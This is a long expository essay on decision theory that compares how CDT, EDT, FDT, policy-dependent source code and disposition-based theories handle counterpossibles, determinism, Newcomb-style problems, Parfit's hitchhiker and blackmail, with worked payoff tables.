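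A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the inductor sets new prices, while a slow process of deduction produces more theorems. The main condition is that no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the inductor kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digits that nobody can predict. A trader could profit in the long run by repeatedly selling these shares, because only about a tenth of them pay out. The inductor therefore has to learn to price them at about 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues show that some computable algorithm meets the condition, and that it also learns accurate beliefs about its own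 probabilities.

Logical induction is useful for a program that has read its code but hasn't finished running it. The program can assign a 60% probability to doing X and 40% to doing Y, and can condition on either. Levine suggests that an agent could also use logical induction to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate when the agent has no proof of what that program will do.

Garrabrant and colleagues say explicitly that logical induction is not a decision-making algorithm, and most of its good properties hold only in the long run. A decision theory built on it also fails at Troll Bridge. Demski describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, faces the bridge repeatedly, and occasionally acts at random. In this version the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it finds the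 proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing, even though its experience favors continuing.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two further problems. In one, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 and also gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The agent learns from its occasional random choices. A single random choice doesn't change what the predictor expects, so whatever the agent usually does, it gets more on these occasions by taking the $10. It therefore ends up almost always taking the $10 and misses the large reward. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and better probabilities for logical claims don't solve it.

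In the other problem, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent, except that the agent knows one bit that the predictor doesn't. Whether the agent gets the reward depends on what the predictor expects it to do if the bit has a certain value. To do well, the agent would have to choose a policy as if it didn't know the bit. We can say how an agent should set aside an observation, as FDT's calculation for Transparent Newcomb does, but it is less clear how an agent should set aside something it has worked out.

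There has been some progress since. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it did something should equal its expectations conditional on doing it, because otherwise a bettor could offer it bets it is sure to lose. This favours EDT, although he still regards Troll Bridge as a real problem for EDT, one he thinks there are ways out of. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their future actions meet some standard. The obstacle doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

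### Uncertainty in place of counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, argued in 2020 that we should give up the counterpossible supposition altogether. She begins with a robot much like the one above. It learns that its source code is A, believes it can do either X or Y, and does X. Later it simulates A with the observations it had at the time, and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have done Y with the same code and observations, it has to imagine a world in which A returns Y, and that world is incoherent.

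Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While deciding, the robot doesn't know whether it will do X or Y. That uncertainty is all it needs to consider material conditionals such as "if I do X, I get at least $10" and choose the act with the best guaranteed result.

But this uncertainty doesn't last. Once the robot knows that it did X, every material conditional that begins "if I do Y" is vacuously true. The same problem arises for a faster computer that worked out in advance that the robot would do X. For the computer, "if the robot does Y, the result is Z" is true whatever Z is, so it can't use these conditionals to judge whether the robot chose well. Spurious proofs are also a danger, because the robot may become certain of its act before it has acted.

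Demski, who commented on Taylor's proposals, thinks that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals. He would treat them as basic, not as ratios of other probabilities, which would be undefined for an act with probability zero. The agent could then have a definite expectation about such an act. He claims that an agent rather like an EDT agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge in this way. But the agent would still need a reason to have one expectation rather than another, and it couldn't get that reason from the ratios.

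### Different acts, different code

Taylor's other alternative is policy-dependent source code. Each program implements only one policy, though many programs can implement the same one. So if the robot had done Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been something else, such as B, and the robot would have seen B. On this view, the robot's mistake was to assume that it would have seen the same code if it had acted differently.

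This is a version of the contingent reading, since B is a program the robot could have had. Taylor adds that the robot must also revise what it has seen.

That is why she has the robot evaluate whole policies. Suppose that each robot reads its own code on a screen before it acts, and that the screen is always right. Here are three policies that a robot might have:

| On seeing A | On seeing any other code | Program | What the screen shows | What the robot does |
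|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | A | A | X |
| Y | Y | B | B | Y |
| Y | X | C | C | X |

The robots that run B and C would both do Y on seeing A, but neither ever sees A, and the one that runs C actually does X. So "What if I did Y on seeing A?" has no single answer unless we specify the robot's whole policy, including what it would do on seeing other code.

The robot reads the screen before it acts, but what it reads depends on what it would go on to do. Taylor accepts this and gives up the usual assumption that what an agent does can make a difference only to later events and observations. She admits that this makes decision problems harder to analyse. What the robot reads and what it does both depend on the program its engineers installed, so no signal has to travel back in time.

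A commenter compared learning one's source code to learning what a reliable predictor has predicted. The comparison is helpful, because the robot is in much the same position as someone who sees the full box in Transparent Newcomb. If it takes what it sees as given, only one act is consistent with it. Taylor's robot therefore chooses its policy without taking its observations as given, although it can still use what it learns by logical reasoning. (If the screen can be wrong, the robot might see A while running C, and what it does on seeing A would then matter directly.)

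Policy-dependent source code gives a simple answer to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent can prove that its code takes the $5. It concludes that an agent with a policy of taking the $10 would have different code and would get $10, rather than that taking the $10 would lead to nothing. It can then see that taking the $10 is the better policy. Taylor says that the chicken rule is therefore unnecessary.

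### Lucky variants

Demski mainly objects that a world in which the robot runs different code might be very different in other ways. If the code is different, its programmers wrote something different, and there must be some reason why they did. Taylor agrees that the supposition has consequences for the past, and says it would eventually lead back to something that could have been otherwise, such as a random event, the initial conditions of the universe or even the laws of physics.

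Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between going left, which always pays $10, and going right, which pays $5. By now it should have learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine being a program that would go right after all this experience. Perhaps programs like that mostly exist in worlds where this choice almost never comes up and where going right usually pays $100. The robot would then expect $100 from going right, so it would go right.

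Demski also describes how this might happen repeatedly, with a series of variants of the robot that each have an exception built into their code. The tenth variant goes right if at least ten turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than a tenth of them. The twentieth follows the same rule, with twenty turns and a twentieth. The worlds that produce such odd programs may be odd themselves, and in some of them, say one in ten, the rewards may be far higher than any in the real world. At least one of the first ten variants is then likely to receive such rewards.

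Suppose it is the tenth. Whenever the real robot has gone right on no more than a tenth of its turns, this lucky variant would go right. The robot finds the variant's life attractive, so it goes right too. It can never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, and it earns about $9.50 a turn instead of $10. Demski stresses that he is guessing how such an agent would reason, since Taylor hasn't specified a full decision procedure.

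Taylor replied that the counterpossible supposition is stranger still. Suppose the robot believes that it maximises a utility function on which going left is clearly better. If we then suppose that it goes right, we could say that going right maximises that function after all, that the robot maximises a different function, or that it is not a maximiser. The counterpossible reading takes the first option, so we have to accept that the fixed calculation of what maximises the function comes out as "right". Taylor finds this much harder to imagine than the robot having other goals or making mistakes.

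She is probably right about which supposition is easier to imagine, but this doesn't fully answer Demski, who worries that the supposition will lead the robot to choose badly. The robot will go left even if it supposes something impossible, as long as it keeps the rewards at $10 and $5, but it may go right if it supposes something natural under which the rewards change.

Taylor acknowledges that the more exceptions a robot makes, the more evidence it has that an unusual process produced it. She compares this to Smoking Lesion and expects her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT, since under both, the agent treats what sort of agent it is as a consequence of its policy. Demski finds the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expects it to run into the problem he described.

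The comparison with EDT suggests that the trouble arises because the robot treats its different code as evidence about the rest of the world, as an agent does when she conditions on her type. If it intervened on its code instead, the rewards would stay the same. Another commenter, drawing on Pearl's work, proposed something like this, in which we imagine a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal, in which the code changes as little as possible. The robot can then compare $10 with $5 without inferring anything about the engineers who would have written A′.

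A small change to the code also helps to settle which program the robot should imagine. Taylor agrees that her proposal leaves this question open. She thinks that the choice of program often makes no difference, and that in some problems we can specify a family of programs, but that a theoretical problem remains.

The small change also has a drawback. Taylor points out that a special case in the code is a "stupid" way to do something, and that a troll could punish it. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge under any robot whose code contains an exception for bridges. A robot whose code makes it wade has to imagine crossing as A′, which contains such an exception, so it expects an explosion. A robot whose ordinary rules recommended crossing would get across safely.

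## Whether causal decision theory also supposes the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to people who dislike the counterpossible that causal decision theorists suppose impossible things too. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Carl, the CDT agent in their examples, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He says that if he had taken only the opaque box, he would have left with nothing, because it was empty. But then a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

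They compare this to handing somebody a well-functioning calculator that is working out 6288 + 1048, and asking her to imagine that it shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. Put together, their argument is as follows:

1. Carl's decision function returns "two boxes" for his inputs.
2. Carl does what his decision function returns.
3. When he considers taking one box, CDT tells him to change his act and its effects and to hold everything else fixed.
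4. His act doesn't affect what the function returns, so he holds that fixed.
5. He therefore imagines taking one box while the function that determines his act returns "two boxes", which is impossible.
6. FDT agents also imagine something impossible, so the impossibility is no reason to prefer CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only difference is a practical one. Carl complains that predictors punish rationality, while Fiona gets rich.

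### A slip or a different function

The fifth step is doubtful, because a calculator that shows 3159 is perfectly possible. It is just broken. What couldn't exist is a calculator that works properly and shows 3159. In Carl's case, three facts together entail that he takes both boxes:

- This function returns "two boxes" for these inputs.
- Carl uses this function with these inputs.
- Carl does what the function he uses returns.

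To imagine taking one box, Carl has to give up at least one of these facts. Under FDT, he gives up the fact about the function, which is a necessary truth. Under CDT, he can instead give up either of the facts about himself, which are contingent.

Pearl's intervention seems not to hold fixed the fact that Carl does what his function returns. It cuts the arrow from Carl's predisposition to his act, so he acts against his predisposition, much as he would if his hand slipped.

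Schwarz would give up the fact that Carl uses this function with these inputs. He answers the claim that CDT holds the decision function's behaviour fixed with "Who says that?" He would have thought that when we ask what would happen if somebody took one box, we are considering a situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing. He adds that Lewis's, Joyce's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's plausibly doesn't.

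This reply requires reading "her decision function" *de dicto* or changing the inputs. If we read the phrase *de re* and keep the inputs the same, Schwarz would be making exactly the supposition that FDT uses. He can still recommend taking both boxes, because the supposed difference can begin just before the choice, too late to affect a brain scan like Omar's.

Now suppose Carl has read a full description of his function and worked out that it returns "two boxes". The supposition that he takes one box then conflicts with something he knows. But the same happens whenever we suppose an act that we know we won't perform, and it doesn't make the supposition impossible. The supposition would be impossible only if Carl also had to hold fixed that he uses this function with these inputs and does what it returns, which CDT doesn't require.

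If Carl doesn't know which function he uses, he may already give some probability to using one that recommends one box. In those situations he doesn't have to change anything, and in the others he can suppose the same slip or late change as before. Ignorance doesn't help an FDT agent in the same way, because one of her two suppositions is impossible whether or not she knows what her function returns.

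### When the past and the laws settle the act

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later. A deterministic agent, they say, can truly take only one action, just as a function can have only one output for a given input. Anyone who objects that FDT agents can't control a function's output should therefore also deny that deterministic CDT agents can control their actions.

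This comparison leaves out the fact that the past and the laws that settle Carl's act could have been different, whereas a function's output would be the same whatever they were. "Carl takes one box" is therefore logically possible, even if it conflicts with the actual past and laws. But we do get a contradiction if we suppose that he takes one box while keeping both the past and the laws fixed.

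CDT seems to require us to hold both the distant past and the laws fixed when we compare our options. *Decision-making under determinism* (Schwarz 2014) explains that we should do so because we control neither. But under determinism, the past and the laws jointly entail what we will do, which we do control.

According to McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if we had chosen differently in a deterministic world, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Lewis thought the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" would have violated the laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr instead thinks the laws would have held and the past would have been different, usually in microscopic details that nobody cares about. Either way, we consider only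 possible worlds. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two cases that show the drawbacks of these views.

### Betting on the Past

Ahmed presented his first case in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014). Let P say that the world was in a certain kind of state long ago. An agent is certain of the deterministic laws, and knows that if P is true they lead her to take Bet 2, and that if P is false they lead her to take Bet 1. The payoffs here come from Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism.)

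| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $2 | Lose $10 |

The agent can't affect the distant past, and Bet 1 is better by $8 if P is true and by $9 if P is false, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $2. CDT therefore recommends a certain loss over a certain gain. Bet 1 looks attractive because of the $10, which she knows she could win only if the laws were broken.

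Schwarz is not convinced that this is a mistake. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he notes that the case looks very much like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world in place of the prediction, and he has a weak intuition in favor of CDT. He also warns that the story is easy to misread. If the bookmaker learns whether P is true by watching which bet the agent takes, her winnings depend on her act and not on the past, and CDT recommends Bet 2 as well.

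### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz does agree with Ahmed about the other case. A scientist has excellent evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L, and is almost certain that L is true. She has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right, with utility 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Surely she should endorse L.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, show how CDT permits her to deny it if we accept Lewis's account of counterfactuals:

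1. Suppose that she endorses L and is right. The past and L then entail that she endorses it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false, and she would have been right to deny it.
2. Suppose instead that she denies L, but would have been right if she had endorsed it. L is then true in the closest world in which she endorses it, so the past and L entail that she does. The actual past is the same, and yet she actually denies L. So L is actually false, and she is right to deny it.
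3. Whenever endorsing L would make her right, then, so would denying it. Denying it therefore has at least as high an expected utility.

Schwarz thinks denying L is the better choice for a scientist, because L might be false whatever she does, and then only denying it would make her right. If she followed this advice, she would have to tell her colleagues that she believes L, but that it would have been false if she had endorsed it.

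The problem also affects ordinary choices. In an example of Dorr's that Schwarz discusses in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Frank has devoted his life to defending L and is fairly sure he won't give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's account, if he did give the money, L would probably be false and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. So according to CDT he shouldn't give it, even if he would like to.

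Dorr's account avoids this, because L stays true whatever Frank or the scientist does. But Williamson and Sandgren change the example so that the scientist has to endorse or deny a very specific hypothesis H about the past. She is almost certain of H, and also believes in determinism. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, the same three steps permit her to deny H. The table shows the verdict for each way of supposing:

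| What the agent holds fixed | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Betting on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past (Lewis) | Bet 1 | May deny L | Endorse H |
| The laws (Dorr) | Bet 2 | Endorse L | May deny H |
| Both | Bet 1 | Endorse L | Endorse H |

To endorse both L and H, the agent has to hold both fixed, which seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares. But she still doesn't reach Ahmed's verdict in Betting on the Past. P is a fact about the past, so she holds it fixed and takes Bet 1.

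### What could give way instead

One of Williamson and Sandgren's proposals uses impossible worlds to hold both L and the past fixed. In the closest world where the scientist denies L, L is still true and the past is the same, even though L and the past together entail that she endorses L. Apart from this inconsistency, the world is meant to be as much like a possible one as it can be.

So some causal decision theorists accept what Yudkowsky and Soares say all of them need. But "If the scientist denied L, she would be wrong" still isn't a counterpossible, since she could have denied L. We evaluate it at an impossible world, whereas in FDT the supposition itself is impossible.

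Schwarz considered a similar idea in 2014. We could treat the past and the laws as a state in which denying L leads to a false statement, without describing the rest of the situation. But he worried that if the outcome included the past, the laws and the denial, it would be contradictory, and it isn't clear how to assign a utility to a contradictory outcome.

Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal uses only possible worlds. When scientists debate the laws, they care about the laws of the actual world, so we can read the scientist's statement as being about those laws. Suppose L is actually true. If she had denied it, the laws would have been different, but her statement would still have been about the actual laws, and so it would have been false. This is the same distinction between rigid and non-rigid readings, applied to "the laws" instead of "my decision function". If someone insists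 on the non-rigid reading, Williamson and Sandgren can reply that it doesn't describe a coherent decision, because the agent's act would affect which states of the world obtain.

For Betting on the Past, Sandgren and Williamson propose Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first sets aside any outcome that she knows would require breaking the laws. For each act, she then adjusts her probabilities to the states that remain and calculates expected utility as in CDT. Bet 1 can then only lose her $1 and Bet 2 can only win her $2, so she takes Bet 2. In the standard Newcomb problem, every outcome is compatible with the laws, so she still takes both boxes.

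If the laws guaranteed that the predictor was right, though, a two-boxer could find a full box only if the laws were broken. The theory would then presumably recommend taking one box, and Carl would not have to imagine that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. Sandgren and Williamson leave open what an agent should do if she is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws. If only certainty counts, she should go back to Bet 1.

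Joyce replies to Ahmed that these cases aren't real decisions. If every state in the description of a problem entails a single act, the agent is finding out what she will do rather than choosing. On this view she doesn't have to let anything vary, but she also gets no advice.

Sandgren and Williamson object with a case that has three acts and three states. Each state rules out one act, so the agent always has a choice between the other two. A is worth 100 in the state that rules it out and 0 in the others. Each of B and C is worth 0 in the state that rules it out and 10 in the others. If the agent thinks the states are equally likely, CDT values A at about 33 and the other acts at about 7 each. But A can only bring her 0, while B and C are each certain to bring her 10. Joyce can't say here that the agent has no choice, and the agent clearly shouldn't choose A.

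In his later post, Schwarz is tempted to agree with Joyce that CDT gives no verdict in Ahmed's two cases, but for a different reason. He suspects that subjunctive supposition is undefined for the propositions those cases involve.

### Does everyone need counterpossibles?

Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the difficulty doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's or Dorr's account, because no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them can both endorse L in Betting on the Laws and recommend taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

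EDT recommends one-boxing, so it can accept this result. But Schwarz's 2014 post also describes a case that is awkward for EDT. In it, the scientist has strong evidence for both L and a claim about the past, which together entail that she will accept their conjunction. If she rejects the conjunction, it must be false, so she is certain to be right, whereas if she accepts it she is only very likely to be right. Conditioning therefore favours rejecting it, and so does any other way of supposing that considers only possible worlds. Schwarz thinks that intuitively she should accept it. This intuition seems less secure than the one about L alone, since rejecting the conjunction would guarantee that she was right.

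Unlike the other theories, FDT lets its agent suppose that the function returns "deny" while the past and the laws stay the same, and conclude that she would be wrong to deny L. But in Betting on the Past, she also has to decide whether P depends on what the function returns. If P is just a list of where particles were long ago, it seems not to, and FDT then recommends Bet 1, which is certain to lose. If P counts as a perfect prediction of her choice, FDT recommends Bet 2. FDT's formula doesn't settle how to treat P, because it takes the graph of dependencies as given.

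Agents who are certain of the past and of deterministic laws cause trouble for every theory that has them suppose acts they won't perform. A causal decision theorist can still avoid counterpossibles by letting the laws or the past vary, or by giving no verdict, though each option has drawbacks. She faces this choice only because the past and the laws jointly entail the act. FDT's supposition would be impossible even if determinism were false, because a function's output doesn't depend on the past or the laws.

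## Whether the merits of a rule are a reason for an act

An agent who makes the policy supposition works out which rule would serve her best and then does what that rule recommends. The second step needs a defence, because a rule can be a good one to have and still recommend an act that leaves her worse off. Both readings rely on the second step, as did several theories before FDT that judged people's dispositions, which are contingent.

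### Theories of good dispositions

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) distinguishes two sorts of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever gets her the most, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates when doing so benefits everyone involved and she expects the others to cooperate too.

Suppose people can recognise each other's dispositions before they play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twins' game. Two constrained maximisers get $1,000,000 each. A straightforward maximiser gets $1,000, because nobody cooperates with her. But when the time comes to act, a constrained maximiser could get $1,001,000 by defecting against a partner who is about to cooperate. Gauthier holds that she should still cooperate, because an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have.

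Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles Gauthier's theory and a later one by Justin Fisher. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher points out problems in Gauthier's version and develops his own. His agent asks which disposition it would have been best to have from some earlier "critical point" onwards, and acts on it. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if the critical point comes before the prediction. But if somebody predicted her choice before she was born, she had no disposition early enough to affect the prediction. We could move the critical point further back and consider the world's disposition to produce a one-boxer, but it is hard to see how that disposition would be hers.

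Fisher doesn't think intuitions about cases give us a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues for his own on the grounds that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a theory that tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, if she had been able to. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and its value is

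CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. The term ic(w : S) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to w. Conditioning on S yields an evidential version of the theory, and imaging on S a causal one. The supposition is contingent in both, since she could follow any of the strategies.

Meacham applies the theory to Satan's Apple, a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes, first a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she has to leave Eden, which has a value of −10 for her. Accepting any one piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so EDT and CDT both recommend accepting each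 one. She then ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she would have had 0 by refusing them all.

Under cohesive decision theory, Eve may take the first 100 pieces and stop, which is worth almost 1. No strategy is best, because stopping one piece later would always be slightly better, so Meacham allows any strategy that comes close enough. His theory therefore doesn't require her to stop at 100, but he notes that Gauthier's does if she planned in advance to stop there.

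One objection to cohesive decision theory is that an agent has no reason to care what seemed best by her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. Meacham answers that a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, so she still uses what she has learned. An objector who assumes that the only reasonable policy is to maximise expected utility by one's current probabilities has assumed that the standard theory is right. Meacham would judge cohesive decision theory by whether its recommendations seem correct.

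### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a case from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, paying only makes her $1,000 poorer, so CDT and EDT advise her to keep the money. If she knows that she will follow this advice, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Suppose that the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't:

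- A rule of paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- A rule of not paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Both readings give these figures if the agent doesn't take her rescue as given, because the driver examined her.

One argument for paying starts from precommitment. A CDT or EDT agent in the desert would gladly bind herself to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though already bound. Their agents need no contracts or rituals, which can be expensive and require foresight.

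A defender of the standard theories may reply that the agent is unlucky rather than badly advised, since all she lacks is a way to bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say this about Eve. Meacham objects that giving Eve a way to bind herself gives her a different problem with more options, and that her success in that problem doesn't excuse what the theory requires of her in this one. This seems right, but it also weakens the argument from precommitment. If the two problems are different, the fact that the hitchhiker would have bound herself to an act in one isn't obviously a reason to do it in the other.

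An agent's chance to bind itself may also come too late. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent suggests that FDT gives the best advice beforehand, but that someone who has since learned more should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares replies that even a CDT agent should commit now to acting like an FDT agent in all problems that begin in its future, but that it would not commit to this for problems that have already begun. If the researcher with the virus copied the agent's source code before the agent could modify itself, a CDT agent would still pay him $100 million. Soares finds this unacceptable but admits that no argument could change a true CDT agent's mind, because CDT is internally consistent.

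Yudkowsky and Soares consider the argument from utility more basic than the one from precommitment. People who would pay the driver nearly always live, and people who wouldn't nearly always die. They argue that parents should be delighted to hear that their daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be strange if a different theory were correct and parents had to hide the textbooks from her. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a blog post, quotes someone who used to think Newcomb's problem showed that irrationality sometimes pays. He changed his mind when he decided that he should have been asking which decision *theory* gives the best payoff, rather than which decision does at the time.

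### Blackmail

Schwarz replies with a case in which following the better rule seems absurd. Suppose Clara has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. She is certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing won't deter anyone else.

According to FDT, Clara should refuse, because if she were someone who refuses, she would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz asks how this is even relevant. She *has* received the threat, and avoiding it "isn't on the table". He grants that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

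Whether FDT gives this advice depends on how well the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose ruin would cost Clara $100,000. Let p be the probability that someone who would pay receives a threat, and q the probability that someone who would refuse receives one. A rule of paying then costs p × $1 on average, and a rule of refusing costs q × $100,000, so refusing is the better rule only if q/p is below 0.00001.

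| Chance of a threat for payers (p) | Chance of a threat for refusers (q) | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1 | $100,000 | Pay |
| 99% | 1% | $0.99 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $10 | Pay |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $0.10 | Refuse |

In 2022, a commenter called James took up this point on Schwarz's blog, writing that the post makes a major mistake because FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and even determines how small. Suppose that 1% of the time the blackmailer threatens people without considering what they are like, and otherwise he threatens only those who would pay. FDT then recommends paying any demand below $1,000. Schwarz answered that FDT still recommends against paying some possible blackmailers who are highly but not perfectly reliable.

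Both are right. The last row of the table describes the sort of blackmailer Schwarz needs, but one with the 99% accuracy of the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem is not nearly accurate enough. James quotes Schwarz as assuming only that the blackmailer isn't infallible. The post now also says that he is "extremely reliable", and the example depends on that assumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case, in which the demand is $1,000 and the damage would be $1,000,000. Their agent refuses if the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, since that costs her $900 on average, and she pays if he makes mistakes a little more often. (They print 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays. The break-even rate is 0.1%, so they presumably mean 0.11%.)

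The arithmetic doesn't settle what Clara should do if her blackmailer is the one in the last row. A million people who would pay him lose $1,000,000 in total. Among a million who would refuse, about one receives a threat, and she loses $100,000. The refusers are $900,000 better off as a group, but Schwarz's objection is about the one who suffers ruin to save a dollar.

The refusers might do better still by making an exception for mistakes. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* says that the best disposition is to ignore threats unless they result from an obvious mental glitch, because ignoring those doesn't discourage them. But the exception can't cover a mistake about Clara's own rule, because if she paid whenever someone wrongly took her for a payer, she would be a payer and he would have been right.

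The two readings give different answers if the blackmailer, like Viktor, works out what FDT recommends without examining Clara. On the contingent reading, p then equals q and she should pay, but on the counterpossible reading she should refuse if his calculations are reliable enough.

Someone who pays the driver doesn't have to refuse the blackmailer. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because of her rule, whereas Clara's rule hasn't benefited her by the time the threat arrives. We could say that an agent should stick to a rule only if she is better off for having had it. She would then pay both the driver and the blackmailer. This is less simple than always following the best rule, but it may be closer to what most people think.

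### Which agent to build

An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime might build one that refuses to pay when threatened. Schwarz accepts this but thinks the engineer and the agent are answering different questions, because the engineer can choose how often people will threaten the agent, which the agent can no longer do once it has received a threat.

The engineer's choice also depends on the environment. If somebody gave FDT agents terrible options and CDT agents excellent ones, she should build a CDT agent. That wouldn't show that CDT is a better theory of how to choose among the options one has.

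She could also build an agent that refuses without using FDT. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and a good predictor will leave it alone. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. This is his answer to the worry that evolution should have favoured people who resist threats and cooperate with their twins. James objects that it blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. The objection seems fair if we want to know what a purely selfish agent should do, since a proud agent has a different problem. But it doesn't undermine Schwarz's answer about evolution, because evolution could have given us pride instead of a new decision theory.

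James compares decision problems to the tests that programmers run on software. Each problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if it picks the strategy with the highest score. He claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replies that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails all the tests in James's post. This disagreement already arises in how James sets up the test, because the result depends on what the program scores. In a problem where someone threatens the agent, refusing to pay can win if the program scores strategies before the threat is made, but paying wins if it scores acts afterwards.

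Schwarz prefers to test which theory gives better results across many decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He admits that he can't prove this test is better. The test could also be a problem for CDT, as an example by Arntzenius that Meacham describes shows.

The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

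A CDT agent ignores the predictor, since nothing she does affects the game, and always bets on the Yankees. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 if the predictor has told her she will win, and losing $1 is better than losing $2 if he has told her she will lose. Over ten bets, the CDT agent can expect to win nine and lose one, finishing $7 ahead, while the EDT agent can expect to win one and lose nine, finishing $7 behind.

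Yet if we compare only people who heard the same forecast, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. The EDT agent loses money because she hears the bad forecast more often. She would therefore seem to do better on a test that ignores how problems came about, as does someone who pays a blackmailer. Causal decision theorists can reply that they care about what each bet would have paid, rather than how well different people did. But that measure of success already assumes CDT's way of supposing an act.

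Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar difficulty. They admit that no theory does best in every problem, and claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. A problem is fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in it. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He can find a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but that reading seems to him tailored to FDT.

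Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that fairness is hard to define. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This is a rule about acts, but Fiona always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her result with how a CDT agent does against a copy of itself, but they don't know a general way to convert problems like this.

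### What is up to the agent?

We might accept that an agent should act on the best rule but doubt that she has any choice about which rule she has. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish having a say in which decision procedure one uses from having a say in what act it outputs. Even if agents have no say in their procedure, it doesn't follow that they have no say in the act it outputs.

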